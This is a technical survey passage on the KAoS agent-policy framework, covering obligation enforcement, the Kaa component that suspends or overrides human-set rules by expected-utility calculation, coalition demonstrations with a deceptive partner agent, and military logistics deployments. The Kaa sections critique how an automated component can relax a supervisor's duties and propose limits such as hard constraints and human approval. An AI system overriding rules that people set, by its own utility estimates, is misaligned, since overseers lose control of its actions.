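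All these responses come after the failure, so for many obligations KAoS had to rely on something close to the sanctions that Bradshaw and colleagues associated with norms. In 2003 most of these responses were still only planned, because Uszok and colleagues were still developing the mechanisms KAoS needed to enforce obligations.

Some duties are easier to enforce because another action has to wait for them. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* (2006), give the example of a policy that robots must warn before moving. An enforcer could delay the movement until the robot had given its warning. The infrastructure can also carry out some duties itself. In an example from Jung and colleagues, the system must log or forward any information an actor receives about a particular topic. Neither method helps much with the five-minute report,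 because it has to come from the agent and no other action waits for it.

### From a trigger to a required action

An obligation policy takes effect when its trigger occurs. In the 2004 ontology, the trigger was a class of actions stored with the controlled action class, so KAoS could recognise a triggering event the same way it recognised a forbidden action. Some triggers are harder to fit into this scheme. One 2008 example requires an operator to end a transmission after two hours. The passage of time is not an action by any agent, so a timer has to supply the event. Uszok and colleagues listed the handling of time among their subjects for future research.

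The trigger and the duty usually have to refer to the same thing. For example, a policy might require a robot to notify its teammates when it fails. Unless the policy links the robot in the trigger to the robot in the duty, one failure could oblige every robot to send a notification. Similarly, if a secret message must go into an audit log, logging some other message should not fulfill the duty. The 2008 version made these links by comparing properties, much as the printer rule compares a user's department with a printer's owner.

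In the 2004 version, an application could use the "Get Obligations" query before acting to retrieve the actions that would become mandatory after a given action or event. When an agent attempted an action, KAoS first checked whether the action was permitted and collected the resulting obligations only if it was. For example, a robot that the guard would not allow to move had no obligation to beep first.

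In 2008, the guard returned an actor's obligations in order from most to least important. If an external event created obligations for other actors, KAoS tried to find those actors and forward the obligations to them. The ranking helps a robot that cannot meet all its obligations at once, but it does not show how many the robot has time to meet.

The guard described required actions in the same data structure that enforcers used to describe attempted ones. An application that handled obligations had to interpret this description and act on it. Obligations therefore required more of an application than authorization did, because a program can be subject to a prohibition without containing any code that deals with KAoS. For robots, the team put much of the necessary code in a wrapper around each machine's own control software. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues write in *Policy Management across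 Multiple Platforms and Application Domains* (2008) that policies could use this wrapper to make a robot signal, log an event or request permission.

Developers could add three extensions to a guard for handling obligations. The Obligation Action Instantiator helped customise the required action. For example, if a policy requires robots to warn before moving, a robot with a speaker could beep and one with only lights could flash. One general policy can cover both, provided somebody has connected "warn" to something each robot can do.

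The Obligation Monitor watched whether actors fulfilled their duties and notified the responsible parties of "perceived violations". A perceived violation might not be a real one. If an agent sent its five-minute report over a radio link that then failed, the monitor would detect the same silence as if the agent had crashed. Jung and colleagues had allowed a policy to specify a penalty, defined as a class of actions to take after a violation. If KAoS applied a penalty as soon as one report went missing, it would sometimes punish an agent for a network fault. Notifying a person first would give her a chance to find out what happened.

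The Obligation Redirector passed a duty to another actor. This is useful when the event that creates a duty also prevents the actor from carrying it out. For example, a robot that must tell its teammates about a failure may have lost its radio, and a teammate that can detect the failure could notify the others instead. The substitute needs both the ability and the permission to perform the action, and taking on the duty may delay its own work. Uszok and colleagues do not explain how the redirector chose a substitute or what it did if the substitute also failed.

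### What Kaa could change

Choosing a good substitute means weighing one robot's work against another's, and sometimes the better choice is to drop the duty or relax a prohibition that blocks it. The team built a component called Kaa (short for "KAoS adjustable autonomy") to make such choices. It could change agents' permissions and obligations as circumstances changed.

In 2004, Jung and colleagues argued that a system should keep what an actor is capable of doing in balance with what policies allow or require it to do. An unsophisticated agent with too much freedom is like a child left unsupervised in rush-hour traffic, while a capable agent with too many constraints never achieves what it could. People want to delegate as much work as they trust the system to do adequately.

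At the time, the team hoped that within several months it would complete a formal model for adjusting autonomy. *Kaa* (2005) introduces a working version, which used OWL ontologies and decision-theoretic algorithms to determine what, if anything, to change in a given context. The team demonstrated it in research, sponsored by the Office of Naval Research, on clearing naval mines with human-robot teams.

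Kaa monitored various aspects of a team's performance and could adjust four things, which Johnson and colleagues called possibility, performability, authorization and obligation. The first two concern what an actor can do, and the others concern what policy allows or requires. Suppose a robot must guard a gate but cannot reach it because a pallet blocks the only route outside a restricted area:

| What Kaa adjusts | What the term covers | A possible change at the gate |
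|---|---|---|
| Possibility | What circumstances allow | Have someone move the pallet |
| Performability | What the actor can do with its abilities and resources | Send a second robot to help push the pallet aside |
| Authorization | What policy allows | Let the robot cross the restricted area |
| Obligation | What policy requires | Release the robot from guarding the gate |

These adjustments affect one another. Jung and colleagues pointed out that a duty commits some of an actor's resources and so reduces what else it can do. Releasing the robot from the gate makes it available for other work, and sending a second robot to help takes that robot away from its own work. Permitting an agent more actions also increases the computation it needs for planning, because it has more options to consider.

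Adjustment could also mean tightening the rules. Jung and colleagues thought an agent's permissions should not extend beyond what it could probably achieve. For instance, a lower speed limit than usual would suit a robot whose brakes were wearing out.

### Ranking the options

Kaa ranked possible changes with an influence diagram, a graph of decisions, uncertain events and utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad an outcome is. Arrows show which of these affect which others. For a robot on guard duty, one arrow might run from the choice of sensor to the chance of detecting an intruder, and another from detection to the utility of the outcome.

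The standard way to choose is to calculate the expected utility of each option:

```
EU(a)  =  sum over all outcomes s of   P(s | a, e) × U(a, s)
```

Here *a* is an option, *e* is what the program has observed, P is the probability of an outcome given *a* and *e*, and U is the utility of the outcome, including the cost of the option. The program recommends the option with the highest total, which may be to change nothing.

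In their 2008 paper, Johnson and colleagues give the example of a robot that has a duty to detect motion when its camera fails. A second component called Kab, for "KAoS adaptive backup", worked with Kaa to find workarounds for recurring kinds of failure. Here Kab could suggest that the robot use its sonar instead, that another robot take over the duty, or both. Kaa then weighed the costs and benefits of all the feasible options, including suspending the duty.

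The paper gives no probabilities or utilities for this decision, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of passing during the watch, and missing one has a utility of −100. Using the sonar lowers utility by 1 and detects 70% of intruders. Bringing in another robot lowers utility by 8, because that robot has to leave its own post, but its camera detects 95%. If the two sensors fail independently, using both misses 1.5% of intruders (30% of 5%).

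| Option | Cost of the option | Chance of missing an intruder who passes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the sonar | 1 | 30% | −1 − (0.20 × 0.30 × 100) = −7 |
| Bring in another robot | 8 | 5% | −8 − (0.20 × 0.05 × 100) = −9 |
| Do both | 9 | 1.5% | −9 − (0.20 × 0.015 × 100) = −9.3 |
| Suspend the duty | 0 | 100% | 0 − (0.20 × 1 × 100) = −20 |

The sonar is the best option on these figures, even though the other robot has the better sensor. If the sonar detected fewer than 60% of intruders, bringing in the other robot would be better.

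The chance of an intruder matters more for the duty itself. If it fell from 20% to 1%, the expected utility would be −1.3 for using the sonar and −1 for suspending the duty. Kaa would then recommend suspending a duty that a person had imposed, even though the person had changed nothing and the sonar worked as well as before. If the supervisor regarded a missed intruder as ten times worse, at −1,000, using the sonar would again be better, at −4 against −10 for suspending the duty.

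Whoever supplies these numbers therefore strongly influences which rules stay in force. The supervisor who wrote the duty may never have estimated the chance of an intruder, and may have wanted the robot to keep watch however small that chance was. Neither of the papers by Johnson and colleagues explains who set Kaa's utilities or how the team estimated its probabilities.

### The Transportation Security Robots project

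In 2006, Johnson and colleagues described two uses of Kaa they had explored in the Transportation Security Robots project. In the first, an operator marked a zone that robots were forbidden to move in, and Kaa monitored for emergencies. When it detected a fire inside the zone, it overrode the policy so that robots able to help could enter, which they called a "one time override".

They paraphrased the intended rule as "don't enter this area, unless there is an emergency". An operator who had foreseen a fire could have written that exception as an ordinary policy, such as a higher-ranked permission for suitable robots to enter whenever the zone's state was "on fire". This policy would have used the state conditions that Uszok and colleagues described in 2008. Something would still have had to detect the fire, but no component would have had to decide whether to override the ban.

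Kaa is more useful when nobody has foreseen the emergency. If a tank bursts in the zone and the policies mention only fires, a person or a component has to decide whether robots may go in. But this is also when a mistaken override is hardest to avoid, since no one has considered what the exception should cover. Even in the case of a fire, someone must already have recorded which robots can help. A robot with a camera might be useful for finding people in smoke, but it might also be a hazard if its battery could explode in the heat.

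An override also needs a well-defined end. The 2006 paper does not specify whether "one time" means one entry, one robot or one fire. If the fire went out and the ban took effect again while a robot was still inside, the guard would block its commands to leave, because the ban covers movement anywhere in the zone. The override would have to last until the robot had left, or the ban would need an exception for leaving.

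In the project's second use, people prepared sets of policies for the US government's Homeland Security threat levels. Kaa monitored the posted level and adjusted the policies to match, so the actions robots could take changed as the level moved from green to yellow to red.

This use gives Kaa much less discretion. People write the rules for each level, the government announces the level, and Kaa switches between the sets. A supervisor can read all the sets beforehand and check each for conflicts. The remaining risk is mostly in the switch, because a robot that is out of contact when the level rises to red will keep following the yellow rules.

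### Limits on Kaa's authority

A component that can relax a safety rule must itself be bound by rules. Otherwise the restrictions people set are only as reliable as the component's sensors and estimates, and an attacker could change them without taking over the directory service. In a transport terminal, for example, someone might be able to open a restricted zone to robots by setting off a fire alarm.

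Johnson and colleagues describe Kaa as making "limited automatic adjustments of autonomy consistent with human-defined policy". This phrase needs more detail, because in the fire example Kaa overrode a human-defined policy, the ban on entering the zone. The description makes sense if people had also authorised Kaa to make exceptions in emergencies, but the paper does not show a policy that gave it this authority. The exception was limited in that it applied once and only to robots that could help.

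KAoS already had a way to express firmer limits, since policies could govern changes to other policies. An administrator could therefore have written policies about Kaa itself:

- Kaa may suspend a ban on entering a storage zone during a fire.
- Kaa may not change any policy that protects people from moving robots.
- Kaa must obtain a supervisor's approval before it releases a robot from guard duty.

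Another possible limit is a cap on the priority of the permissions Kaa can issue. To make an exception to a ban, Kaa would need to issue a permission with a higher priority than the ban. If Kaa could issue permissions only up to priority 5, bans with a higher priority would remain in force whatever it calculated. None of the KAoS papers discussed here describes such a cap.

Bradshaw and colleagues mention a related design by Pynadath and Tambe, who combined agents' probabilistic reasoning about autonomy with hard safety constraints. A hard constraint removes an option before the ranking starts, so it protects better than a large negative utility, which a high enough estimate of the benefits can outweigh. Bradshaw and colleagues note that the design assumed similar agents that were willing to cooperate, an assumption KAoS could not make. Excluding unsafe options first does not depend on that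 assumption, though, and would have suited Kaa.

Human approval is the other obvious safeguard. In 2008 Johnson and colleagues wrote that Kaa could adjust autonomy "automatically or semi-automatically", but they did not say which changes required a person's agreement. In the Navy landing-lane exercise, the team's policies did require networking software to get a supervisor's approval before moving robots off their task to restore communications. The same requirement would suit the failed camera, where a short delay probably does little harm. It would work less well for a fire if the supervisor were busy or out of contact, so an administrator would have to decide in advance what Kaa may do when nobody answers.

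The published accounts show that Kaa could make adjustments in demonstrations, but not how often its choices were good. Neither paper by Johnson and colleagues compares Kaa's decisions with an operator's or counts how often it wrongly relaxed a rule. In 2006 they said their next step was quantitative measures of the benefits of policy-based control. Two years later, Uszok and colleagues still listed better probabilistic techniques for automated policy adjustment as future research.

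A fair test would have compared Kaa with an experienced operator and with a fixed set of policies with exceptions written in advance, giving all three the same emergencies and equipment failures. It would also have needed false alarms, because a component that opened the zone at every alarm would score perfectly on real fires alone.

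## The DARPA agent grid and military coalitions

The CoABS Grid was software that let agents built by different groups find each other and exchange messages. DARPA paid for it under Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS), a research programme that ran from 1997 to 2002. The KAoS team used the Grid to try its policies on agents that other people had written, in a series of staged exercises called the Coalition Agents Experiment (CoAX).

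The Grid used Jini, a Java networking technology from Sun Microsystems. A new agent registered with a lookup service, received a unique identifier and advertised what it could do. An agent that needed weather data could ask the lookup service which agent provided it, then send that agent a request directly. If an agent crashed, the Grid soon removed its registration. *Dynamic Agent Systems in the CoAX Binni 2002 Experiment* (Wark, Zschorn and colleagues, 2003) cites tests in which the Grid held up to 10,000 agents without significantly slower lookups. That figure describes the lookup service and does not show how long KAoS would have taken to check messages from that many agents.

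Delivering messages between two systems was easier than making sure both interpreted them the same way. *Coalition Agents Experiment* (Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, 2002) describes an American program that scheduled airlifts and a British one that planned air missions. The American program treated any collection of flights as a mission, while the British one required a mission to end where it began. An intermediate agent translated the airlift schedules, but some routes had no fully valid form in the British program. KAoS could control whether a schedule passed between the programs, but could not ensure that its meaning stayed the same.

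### One class in the registration code

Every Grid agent had to register, and the Grid supplied helper classes that handled most of the registration. The KAoS team wrote a replacement called KAoSGridAgentRegistrationHelper. According to Uszok and colleagues (2003), an agent's developer had to change one class reference to replace the standard helper with the KAoS one. The agent then joined a KAoS domain when it registered, and the domain's policies applied to it. CoAX (2002), a planning document for that year's demonstration, describes an earlier method in which developers had to wrap a Grid agent as a KAoS agent to get the same services.

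An agent that kept the standard helper could still advertise itself and send messages on the Grid, but KAoS could control only how governed agents interacted with it. Administrators had good reason to allow such an agent very little, since they could not correct its behaviour afterwards.

According to the aims in *Binni 2000 (9 Months) Demonstration*, CoAX wanted the agent that supplied air-operations data to be registered with KAoS for the September 2000 demonstration. In CoAX's scene-by-scene outline of the event, however, the planners get their data from an agent that is still outside KAoS. The scenario let them communicate with it because they needed the data.

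### The Binni scenario

Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues report in *The coalition agents experiment* that CoAX ran from February 2000 to October 2002 and had 26 formal partners from Britain, the United States and Australia. Researchers from four organisations led it: IHMC, the University of Edinburgh, the British defence research company QinetiQ and the American company BBN Technologies. They wanted to show that agents could help countries with incompatible command systems work together, even if those countries did not fully trust each other.

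The scenario was adapted from a fictional crisis set around the Red Sea in 2012, after climate change has made desert land fertile. A country called Gao has annexed land from its southern neighbour, Agadez, named it Binni and installed a puppet government. Agadez attacks, and the United Nations sends a coalition that includes American, British and Gao forces. Its commanders plan an operation called Firestorm, in which aircraft will clear a corridor of 5 by 100 kilometres between the two armies so that observers can keep them apart. The scenario is a good test of information-sharing rules because Gao is both a member of the coalition and a party to the war.

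The project held a first run-through in June 2000. *Coalition Agents eXperiment* (Tate, Allsopp and colleagues) lists three main demonstrations: two in Malvern, England, in September 2000 and October 2001, and one at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, in October 2002. The first Malvern demonstration was meant to include about 25 agents in six KAoS domains. The Newport demonstration had over 60 agents from some 20 organisations, and more than a hundred officials and officers attended.

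Domains followed the human organisation. The United States, Britain, Gao, the coalition's headquarters and a group of observer agents each had one. Allsopp and colleagues give the example of a policy that no agent may belong to the American and British domains at once, which would keep an agent from carrying one country's secrets into the other's systems.

In CoAX's *6 Months Demonstration*, each agent belonged to only one domain at a time, and the planning document of March 2002 describes this limit as still in place. A liaison officer's agent, for example, could come under its own country's rules or the headquarters' rules, but not both. IHMC was then rebuilding the domain services so that an agent could belong to several domains, some nested inside others. The planning document also describes the existing policy representation as "very simple" and the DAML version as under development.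 The demonstrations of 2000 and 2001 are therefore evidence that KAoS could control agents from outside their code, but probably not evidence for the ontology reasoning that the team later made central to KAoS.

### A partner under suspicion

In the 2000 story, planners at the coalition's air headquarters use a British program called Master Battle Planner. It receives intelligence from a local agent and from an agent in Gao's domain. When both report on the same thing, the planners prefer Gao's version because they believe it is more up to date.

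Gao takes advantage of this by sending false reports meant to shift the Firestorm corridor to the west, which would leave its army free to advance. An analyst at the headquarters discovers the deception. The domain administrator uses KPAT to write a policy that blocks communication between Master Battle Planner and all agents in Gao's domain. KAoS sends the policy to the guard on the Java virtual machine where the planner's agent runs, and the guard turns on enforcement. From then on, the planners rely on the local agent, whose reports are less frequent but accurate, and redraw the corridor.

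The policy stopped Gao's reports from reaching Master Battle Planner without requiring changes to the planner or consent from Gao's agents. It did not change anyone's preference for those reports. A person, rather than KAoS, detected the lie, as the script required. The ban covered only direct communication between the planner and Gao's domain, so a third agent that subscribed to Gao's reports could have passed the false positions on to the planner.

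Another of Gao's agents in the field was an observer. Gao had asked to put it on a sensor platform that already hosted an observer of Agadez's movements, so that Gao could watch Agadez independently. The coalition agreed, with some misgivings, on condition that Gao's observer join a special subdomain of the observers' domain. Agents in this subdomain ran on Aroma, the virtual machine from Nomads that can limit how much disk and network an agent uses.

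After the headquarters cuts off Gao's intelligence agent, Gao retaliates by using the observer to start a denial-of-service attack. The outline suggests doing this by writing continuously to the hard disk or the network. The screen shows the other agents' processing slowing down. A guard that monitors the observer's resource use detects that it is over the limit and triggers a policy change, and Aroma cuts the resources available to the observer. The original observer continues to watch Agadez. An administrator could tighten the limits further in KPAT. The team had also prepared a version in which the monitoring program only proposed the change and a person made it.

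The guard could lower the observer's rate limits only because the coalition had barred the observer from the start from running on an ordinary Java virtual machine, which has no such limits. Cutting off Gao's intelligence agent hadn't helped, because that ban covered messages to the planners and the observer was attacking the underlying platform. Administrators who want to restrict a partner they don't fully trust have to consider every place the partner's software runs as well as every channel it communicates through.

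Limiting resources can also slow an agent that is doing legitimate work, because heavy network use isn't always a sign of an attack. An observer that suddenly had a whole armoured division to report might write to the network as heavily as an attacker. The script included no such case, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism could slow an agent down, but not how often it would slow the wrong one.

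### Changing the coalition while it was working

The 2001 demonstration moved from planning to the day of the operation. Journalists report that the corridor overlaps a safari park, and with an hour to go the coalition has to locate the elephants by connecting agents on their tracking devices to the planners' displays. Later, Agadez's fighters attack a surveillance aircraft, and an administrator moves the observer agents running on it to a ground station, where they continue from the point they had reached.

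Other systems did much of this. For example, Nomads moved the observers, and Allsopp and colleagues do not mention a KAoS policy governing the move. The part that involved KAoS was adding new agents to existing domains at short notice.

In 2002 the project added a country, Arabello, to its scenario. Two Agadez submarines attack an Australian ship, HMAS Coonawarra, and disable its sensors. Arabello, which has been neutral until then, has good equipment for detecting submarines and offers to help. The coalition needs Arabello's underwater sensor reports quickly, but Arabello doesn't want to reveal everything its sensors detect, and the coalition doesn't want to open all its systems to a country that has just joined.

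The March plan called for linking up Arabello's systems overnight in the scenario's timeline. An administrator would use KPAT to set up the new domain and its policies, and Arabello would receive a process panel, a program that shows its user which tasks are under way and who has to act next. *Policy-Based Management of Coalition Domains using KAoS*, IHMC's poster for the event by Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, claims "rapid integration of new coalition partners" as a result, but gives no time in minutes or hours.

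How quickly Arabello joined depends on whether preparation is counted. Setting up the domain may have taken very little time on the day. But BBN, which played Arabello, was one of the four lead organisations and had known since at least the March plan that it would join, what it would offer and which agents it would communicate with. Each participant also had a "buddy" among the lead organisations to help with integration, whereas a real Arabello would have brought unfamiliar software and had no contact at IHMC to call for help.

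### Withholding a message and altering it

Arabello's content filter is an example of a rule that withholds messages. The enforcer blocks reports on Arabello's own submarines but releases reports on Agadez submarines of the listed class unchanged.

In CoAX, developers used DAML to encode message contents as well as policies, so a report could include an ontology term for its subject. A sonar operator's free-text report would have been much harder to classify.

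Withholding also applies to the whole message. Suppose one report gives the positions of an Agadez submarine and of an Arabello submarine that is following it. If the enforcer releases the report, Arabello reveals its own submarine's position. If the enforcer withholds it, the coalition may lose the best information available that day. The second kind of policy avoids this problem by changing the message.

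The March plan describes a case with the roles reversed, in which Arabello needs readings from Australian sensors. Australia is willing to share them, but only at reduced resolution:

1. At the start, the policies forbid Arabello's agents to communicate with the Australian sensors at all.
2. An administrator uses KPAT to set up a restricted channel. This creates a mobile agent, which travels to the ship that carries the sensors and contains the code for reducing the resolution.
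3. The administrator changes the communication policies so that Arabello's agents may talk to the mobile agent. They still may not talk to the sensors.
4. When Arabello asks for a reading, the mobile agent gets the full version from the sensor, degrades it and sends the result.

For instance, if the sensor located a submarine to within 10 metres, Arabello might receive a position rounded to the nearest kilometre. The plan also lists delaying the information and removing particular data as changes an owner might want.

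The authorization policies in this arrangement are ordinary ones that only control who may communicate with whom. The mobile agent degrades the readings, so Australia's secret is only as safe as that agent's code. A sensible owner would also consider what a partner can infer from many degraded readings, because a long series of rounded positions can reveal a submarine's course quite well.

This was a plan, and in March the type of sensors the ship would carry was still undecided. In the version staged in October, a mobile agent passed readings from the ship's new high-resolution magnetic sensor to the coalition, but Wark and colleagues do not say what, if anything, it removed. The evidence is somewhat stronger for content filtering than for transformation. Allsopp and colleagues, in their article on the whole project, write that KAoS and Nomads enforced both, but IHMC's poster includes filtering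 and not transformation among the policies demonstrated.

People controlled some of the same traffic by hand. In Wark and colleagues' model of the Australian domain, messages to and from the coalition passed through an agent that let the ship's commander accept, reject or modify them. The commander could therefore filter and transform messages too, taking account of things no policy mentioned. Manual review is slower, and it requires the commander's attention even when submarines are attacking the ship.

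### What a script can test

Allsopp and colleagues concluded in 2002 that the demonstrations "corroborate the hypotheses" of the project. Some of the hypotheses were modest enough for demonstrations to support, including the hypothesis that policies could structure the relations among agents and enforce a coalition's rules. A single successful run is good evidence that something is possible, and in these runs an administrator changed what other people's agents could do while the agents were running, without changing their code.

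The demonstrations also showed that at least some coalition rules could be made explicit. The project's list of coalition problems includes the "implicit nature of many coalition policies". Every officer at the headquarters might understand that one should be careful with Gao, but to enter that rule in KPAT, the administrator had to specify which of Gao's agents it covered, which of the coalition's agents it protected and what Gao's agents could no longer do. Writing the rule down makes it easier to check and to withdraw. It also records how little the coalition trusts one of its members, so somebody has to decide whether that member may read it.

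One of CoAX's aims was to show that loosely connected agents are more efficient and effective than single large programs, but the demonstrations didn't include a second headquarters doing the same job with conventional software for comparison. The project's assessment doesn't report error rates or response times for KAoS, or the number of policies the administrators wrote. It mentions a separate study, funded by DARPA's programme, that "reported favorably" on the performance of agent infrastructure, but doesn't include the study's figures.

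A scripted demonstration is weakest as a test of security. The people who staged Gao's attack wanted the audience to see KAoS stop it, so they chose a method that the resource limits could handle and put the attacker on the one virtual machine that had such limits. A hostile programmer would have looked for a method that the limits couldn't handle. The demonstration supports little more than the claim that KAoS and Nomads could contain one known kind of attack under prepared conditions.

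The staging also limits what can be claimed about scale. The 2002 plan allowed for at most nine computers, and participants who could not attend could have their components replaced by films of the screen. It also dropped the requirement that all components connect at the same time. These arrangements were sensible for a two-day event with 20 organisations, but they mean that "over 60 agents" is the total for the demonstration and may exceed the number that KAoS governed at any one moment.

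In 2002, Allsopp and colleagues listed partners that join and leave unpredictably as an aim they had only partly addressed. Arabello's arrival that October made some progress, since the coalition's domains changed during the scenario. But the arrival was scripted, and no partner left suddenly with its agents still running on other partners' machines.

### The Air Force's information services

Some later projects used KAoS with working software services instead of a fictional scenario. The US Air Force's Joint Battlespace Infosphere (JBI) was a programme for distributing military information. Its users could publish reports, subscribe to the kinds they needed and search an archive of old ones. Donnelly and colleagues replaced the built-in access rules of existing JBI services with a connection to KAoS. Four of the six authors worked at Lockheed Martin, so this is also an example of another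 organisation building a system around KAoS, though with help from IHMC.

Their main example is a coalition rule. Officers of allied militaries may read military reports, but not reports based on satellite images, unless the images cover the officer's own area of responsibility. In KAoS this takes three policies, ranked from lowest to highest:

- Coalition officers may read military reports.
- Coalition officers may not read satellite imagery reports.
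- Coalition officers may read satellite imagery reports on their own area.

In an ordinary file system, an administrator could instead give a group called IraqiMilitaryOfficers access to the folder of images of Najaf. But she would have to change the access settings when an officer moved to another city, and two years later it might be hard to tell why the group could open that folder and no others. With the policies, she would only need to update the record of the officer's area, and the rule would stay the same. KAoS also logged each decision with the policy responsible for it, so she could trace a refusal to a human-readable rule.

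Donnelly and colleagues used policies to set delivery priorities as well, and here they found a use for conflicting policies. Suppose one policy gives high priority to anything the Secretary of Defense publishes, and another gives low priority to monthly reports. Then the Secretary publishes a monthly report. The system could let the higher-ranked policy decide, or it could take an average weighted by the policies' ranks:

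```
delivery class  =  (r1 × c1  +  r2 × c2)  /  (r1 + r2)

r  =  rank of a policy
c  =  class it asks for  (Low = 1, Medium = 2, High = 3, Very High = 4)
```

As an example with invented numbers, if the policy on the Secretary has rank 10 and the policy on monthly reports has rank 20, the result is (10 × 3 + 20 × 1) / 30, or about 1.7, which is closest to medium. This kind of compromise makes sense for priorities, since a report can arrive a little sooner or later, but not for permissions, because reading something is either permitted or forbidden.

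The paper's evidence is mostly that its prototypes ran. In one demonstration, a monitoring display showed the logging service reacting at once to a rise in load, and deliveries of sensitive reports changing as the administrators changed the access policies. Donnelly and colleagues write that a few abstract policies can replace thousands of low-level rules, but they don't count the rules in any real system before and after. They call the programming effort relatively modest. Much of it went into altering the services so that they could take decisions from an outside component, and the next team with an old system would have to repeat that work.

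### Sharing the positions of friendly forces

The Army Research Laboratory worked with IHMC on the harder problem of releasing secret information in the field when withholding it could get someone killed. *Regulating the Exchange of Tactical Military Information*, by Bunch, Bradshaw and colleagues, uses the positions of friendly forces as its example. Allied units, aid organisations and local police all need some of this information to avoid shooting at each other or walking into a battle. Each organisation also has rules about what it may pass on.

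The usual solution was to give each organisation a separate network and join the networks at a few guarded gateways that inspect all traffic between them. Bunch and colleagues object that an American and a British soldier standing next to each other, with radios that could connect and permission to share information, would still have to send it through a distant gateway. If the gateway is out of reach, they can't share it. The project therefore put a KAoS guard on every node of a mobile radio network and built the enforcement into the software that passes data from node to node.

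One policy lets US forces send tracking data to UK forces when the recipient is less than 5 kilometres from the sender. The distance condition directly reflects the reason for sharing, which is that units this close together risk hitting each other. But the American guard needs the British unit's position to apply the policy, so the British must already have shared it under their own rules. If each side waits for the other to share first, the policy never takes effect.

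This project also used obligation policies to specify what must be done to a message before it leaves, whereas the policies in the Australian example from CoAX only directed Arabello to a mobile agent that degraded the data. To enforce an obligation policy, the software on the node queries the guard to find out whether it may send the message and what it must do first. It then sets up a component for each required action and sends the message only after they have finished.

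The components could remove chosen fields from a message or delay it until a critical situation was over. They could also make a unit's description vaguer, such as by describing an artillery unit only as a combat unit. One component replaced a unit's identity and position with a "No Fire Zone" on the map, which showed allies where not to shoot without revealing who was there or exactly where they were.

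Policies could also require a person's approval. Bunch and colleagues print one that requires US forces to get approval from an S2, a unit's intelligence officer, before sending tracking data to UK forces, except for symbols that represent signals intelligence. The exception removes the approval requirement for those symbols but does not forbid sending them. Unless another policy forbade sending them or required approval, US forces could send the most sensitive items without approval. Presumably the team had such a policy, but it is easy to omit when people write a rule and its exceptions as separate sentences, and KAoS would not have reported the omission as a conflict.

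Bunch and colleagues report no measurements. They write that most decisions take about as long as a table lookup, but they do not report how long an intelligence officer took to answer. The officer's delay probably matters more. A guard can decide in milliseconds that a message needs approval, but a moving patrol's position may be useless by the time someone has read the request.

The best evidence that the work was useful is that other Army researchers adopted it. A group at the laboratory's Adelphi, Maryland, site, trained by IHMC, used the policy language for unattended ground sensors. A single alert, or several alerts in a given order and period, could trigger a policy. Another group, at Aberdeen, Maryland, used policies to help intelligence analysts find documents for a mission and follow the rules about sharing them. Both were research projects, and the chapter doesn't describe soldiers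 using either in the field.

With the sensors, the question shifted from who may see data to which data should get through first, because the radio links could not carry everything. Administrators could set priorities by policy, and users could request what they currently needed. This is close to network operations, the management of the military network itself, which Uszok and colleagues addressed in their 2011 paper. A mistake in a priority policy is harder to notice than a wrongly blocked message, because no message is blocked and the important report is still in the queue.

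## Logistics agents on Cougaar

KAoS had to govern far more agents in DARPA's logistics system than in the coalition demonstrations. The logistics prototype had 1,092 agents running on more than 85 machines, while the last coalition demonstration had about 60 agents.

By the 1991 Gulf War, the American military's strategy for supplying its forces had become one of "overwhelming mass", as Carrico and Greaves (2007) put it in *Agent Applications in Defense Logistics*. Afterwards the military wanted to replace much of that mass with better planning, and DARPA funded the software for this in two programmes. The Advanced Logistics Project produced Cougaar, the Java agent platform. UltraLog, which began in 2000, aimed to keep a large Cougaar system working in wartime.

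A planning system spread over many machines can survive losing some of them, but it also has more parts that can fail or be attacked. Brinn, Berliner and colleagues (2004) write in *Extending the limits of DMAS survivability* that such systems had typically failed to perform reliably even in well-controlled environments. DARPA wanted UltraLog to solve this problem convincingly enough that other customers would trust agents with their own applications.

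*A Framework to Control Emergent Survivability of Multi Agent Systems* (Helsinger, Kleinmann and Brinn, 2004) states that the programme aimed for a system that would lose no more than 20% of its capabilities and 30% of its performance when it had lost 45% of its information infrastructure. The system had to meet this target under wartime loads and during deliberate attacks on its software. The prototype planned a 180-day deployment and followed it through. The plan had more than 250,000 elements, covering the supply and transport of over 34,000 entities of more than 200 types.

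Between 15 and 20 companies and universities contributed to UltraLog, and KAoS supplied only the policy services.

### Fitting KAoS into the platform

Most of a Cougaar agent's work happens on its blackboard, a store of shared objects that the agent's components read and change. The components that do the planning are called plugins. Suppose a battalion needs 5,000 litres of fuel. A plugin in its agent puts a task requesting the fuel on the blackboard, and a second plugin assigns the task to a depot. Cougaar then delivers the task to the blackboard of the depot's agent, where other plugins work out how to fill the order.

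The KAoS team made the guard a Cougaar service, which other components could request like any other, and the domain manager a Cougaar plugin, which kept its state on a blackboard. Cougaar could save a blackboard and restore it when it restarted an agent on another machine, so the domain manager could recover from a crash using the platform's own mechanism.

The team enforced policies with Cougaar's binders. A binder wraps a component and controls its access to the rest of the infrastructure. When a plugin tries to read the blackboard, for example, its binder can hold the request, query the guard and then pass the request on or refuse it. The plugin's developer doesn't have to write any code for this, though whoever configures the system has to install the binder.

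Bradshaw and colleagues wanted KAoS to govern arbitrarily written components through support added at the platform level. The Cougaar work came closer to this aim than the agent grid, where each agent's developer still had to change a class reference in the registration code.

Policies governed four parts of the infrastructure, and the fuel request could involve all of them:

| Part of Cougaar | What a policy could control | Where it affects the fuel request |
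|---|---|---|
| Naming service | Access to the directory of agents' names and addresses | The battalion's agent looks up the depot's agent |
| Messages | Which agents may communicate, and with what encryption | The request travels to the depot |
| Blackboard | Access to the objects stored there | A plugin at the depot reads the request |
| Servlets (small web programs through which people use the system) | Which users may use which servlets | An officer checks whether the fuel is on its way |

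An attacker who can change the depot's address in the naming service can redirect every order meant for the depot, even though this service may look like the least sensitive of the four. Encryption would stop the attacker from reading the orders, but they still wouldn't reach the depot, so the battalion would get no fuel.

Like any enforcer in an agent platform, a binder cannot intercept a network connection that a plugin opens directly. According to Helsinger and colleagues, UltraLog's other defences for such cases included signed program files, which make it harder to insert altered code, and Java's security manager, which can block direct access to the network or the disk.

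UltraLog used only authorization policies, but these can express some duties as prohibitions. For example, a policy author can rewrite "agents must encrypt their messages" as "agents may not send unencrypted messages", which an enforcer can apply to each message. A duty to report a depot's fuel stock every hour cannot be rewritten this way. Logistics depends heavily on such reports, but UltraLog provides no evidence about how well KAoS could enforce the duty to send them.

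### One rule as four prohibitions

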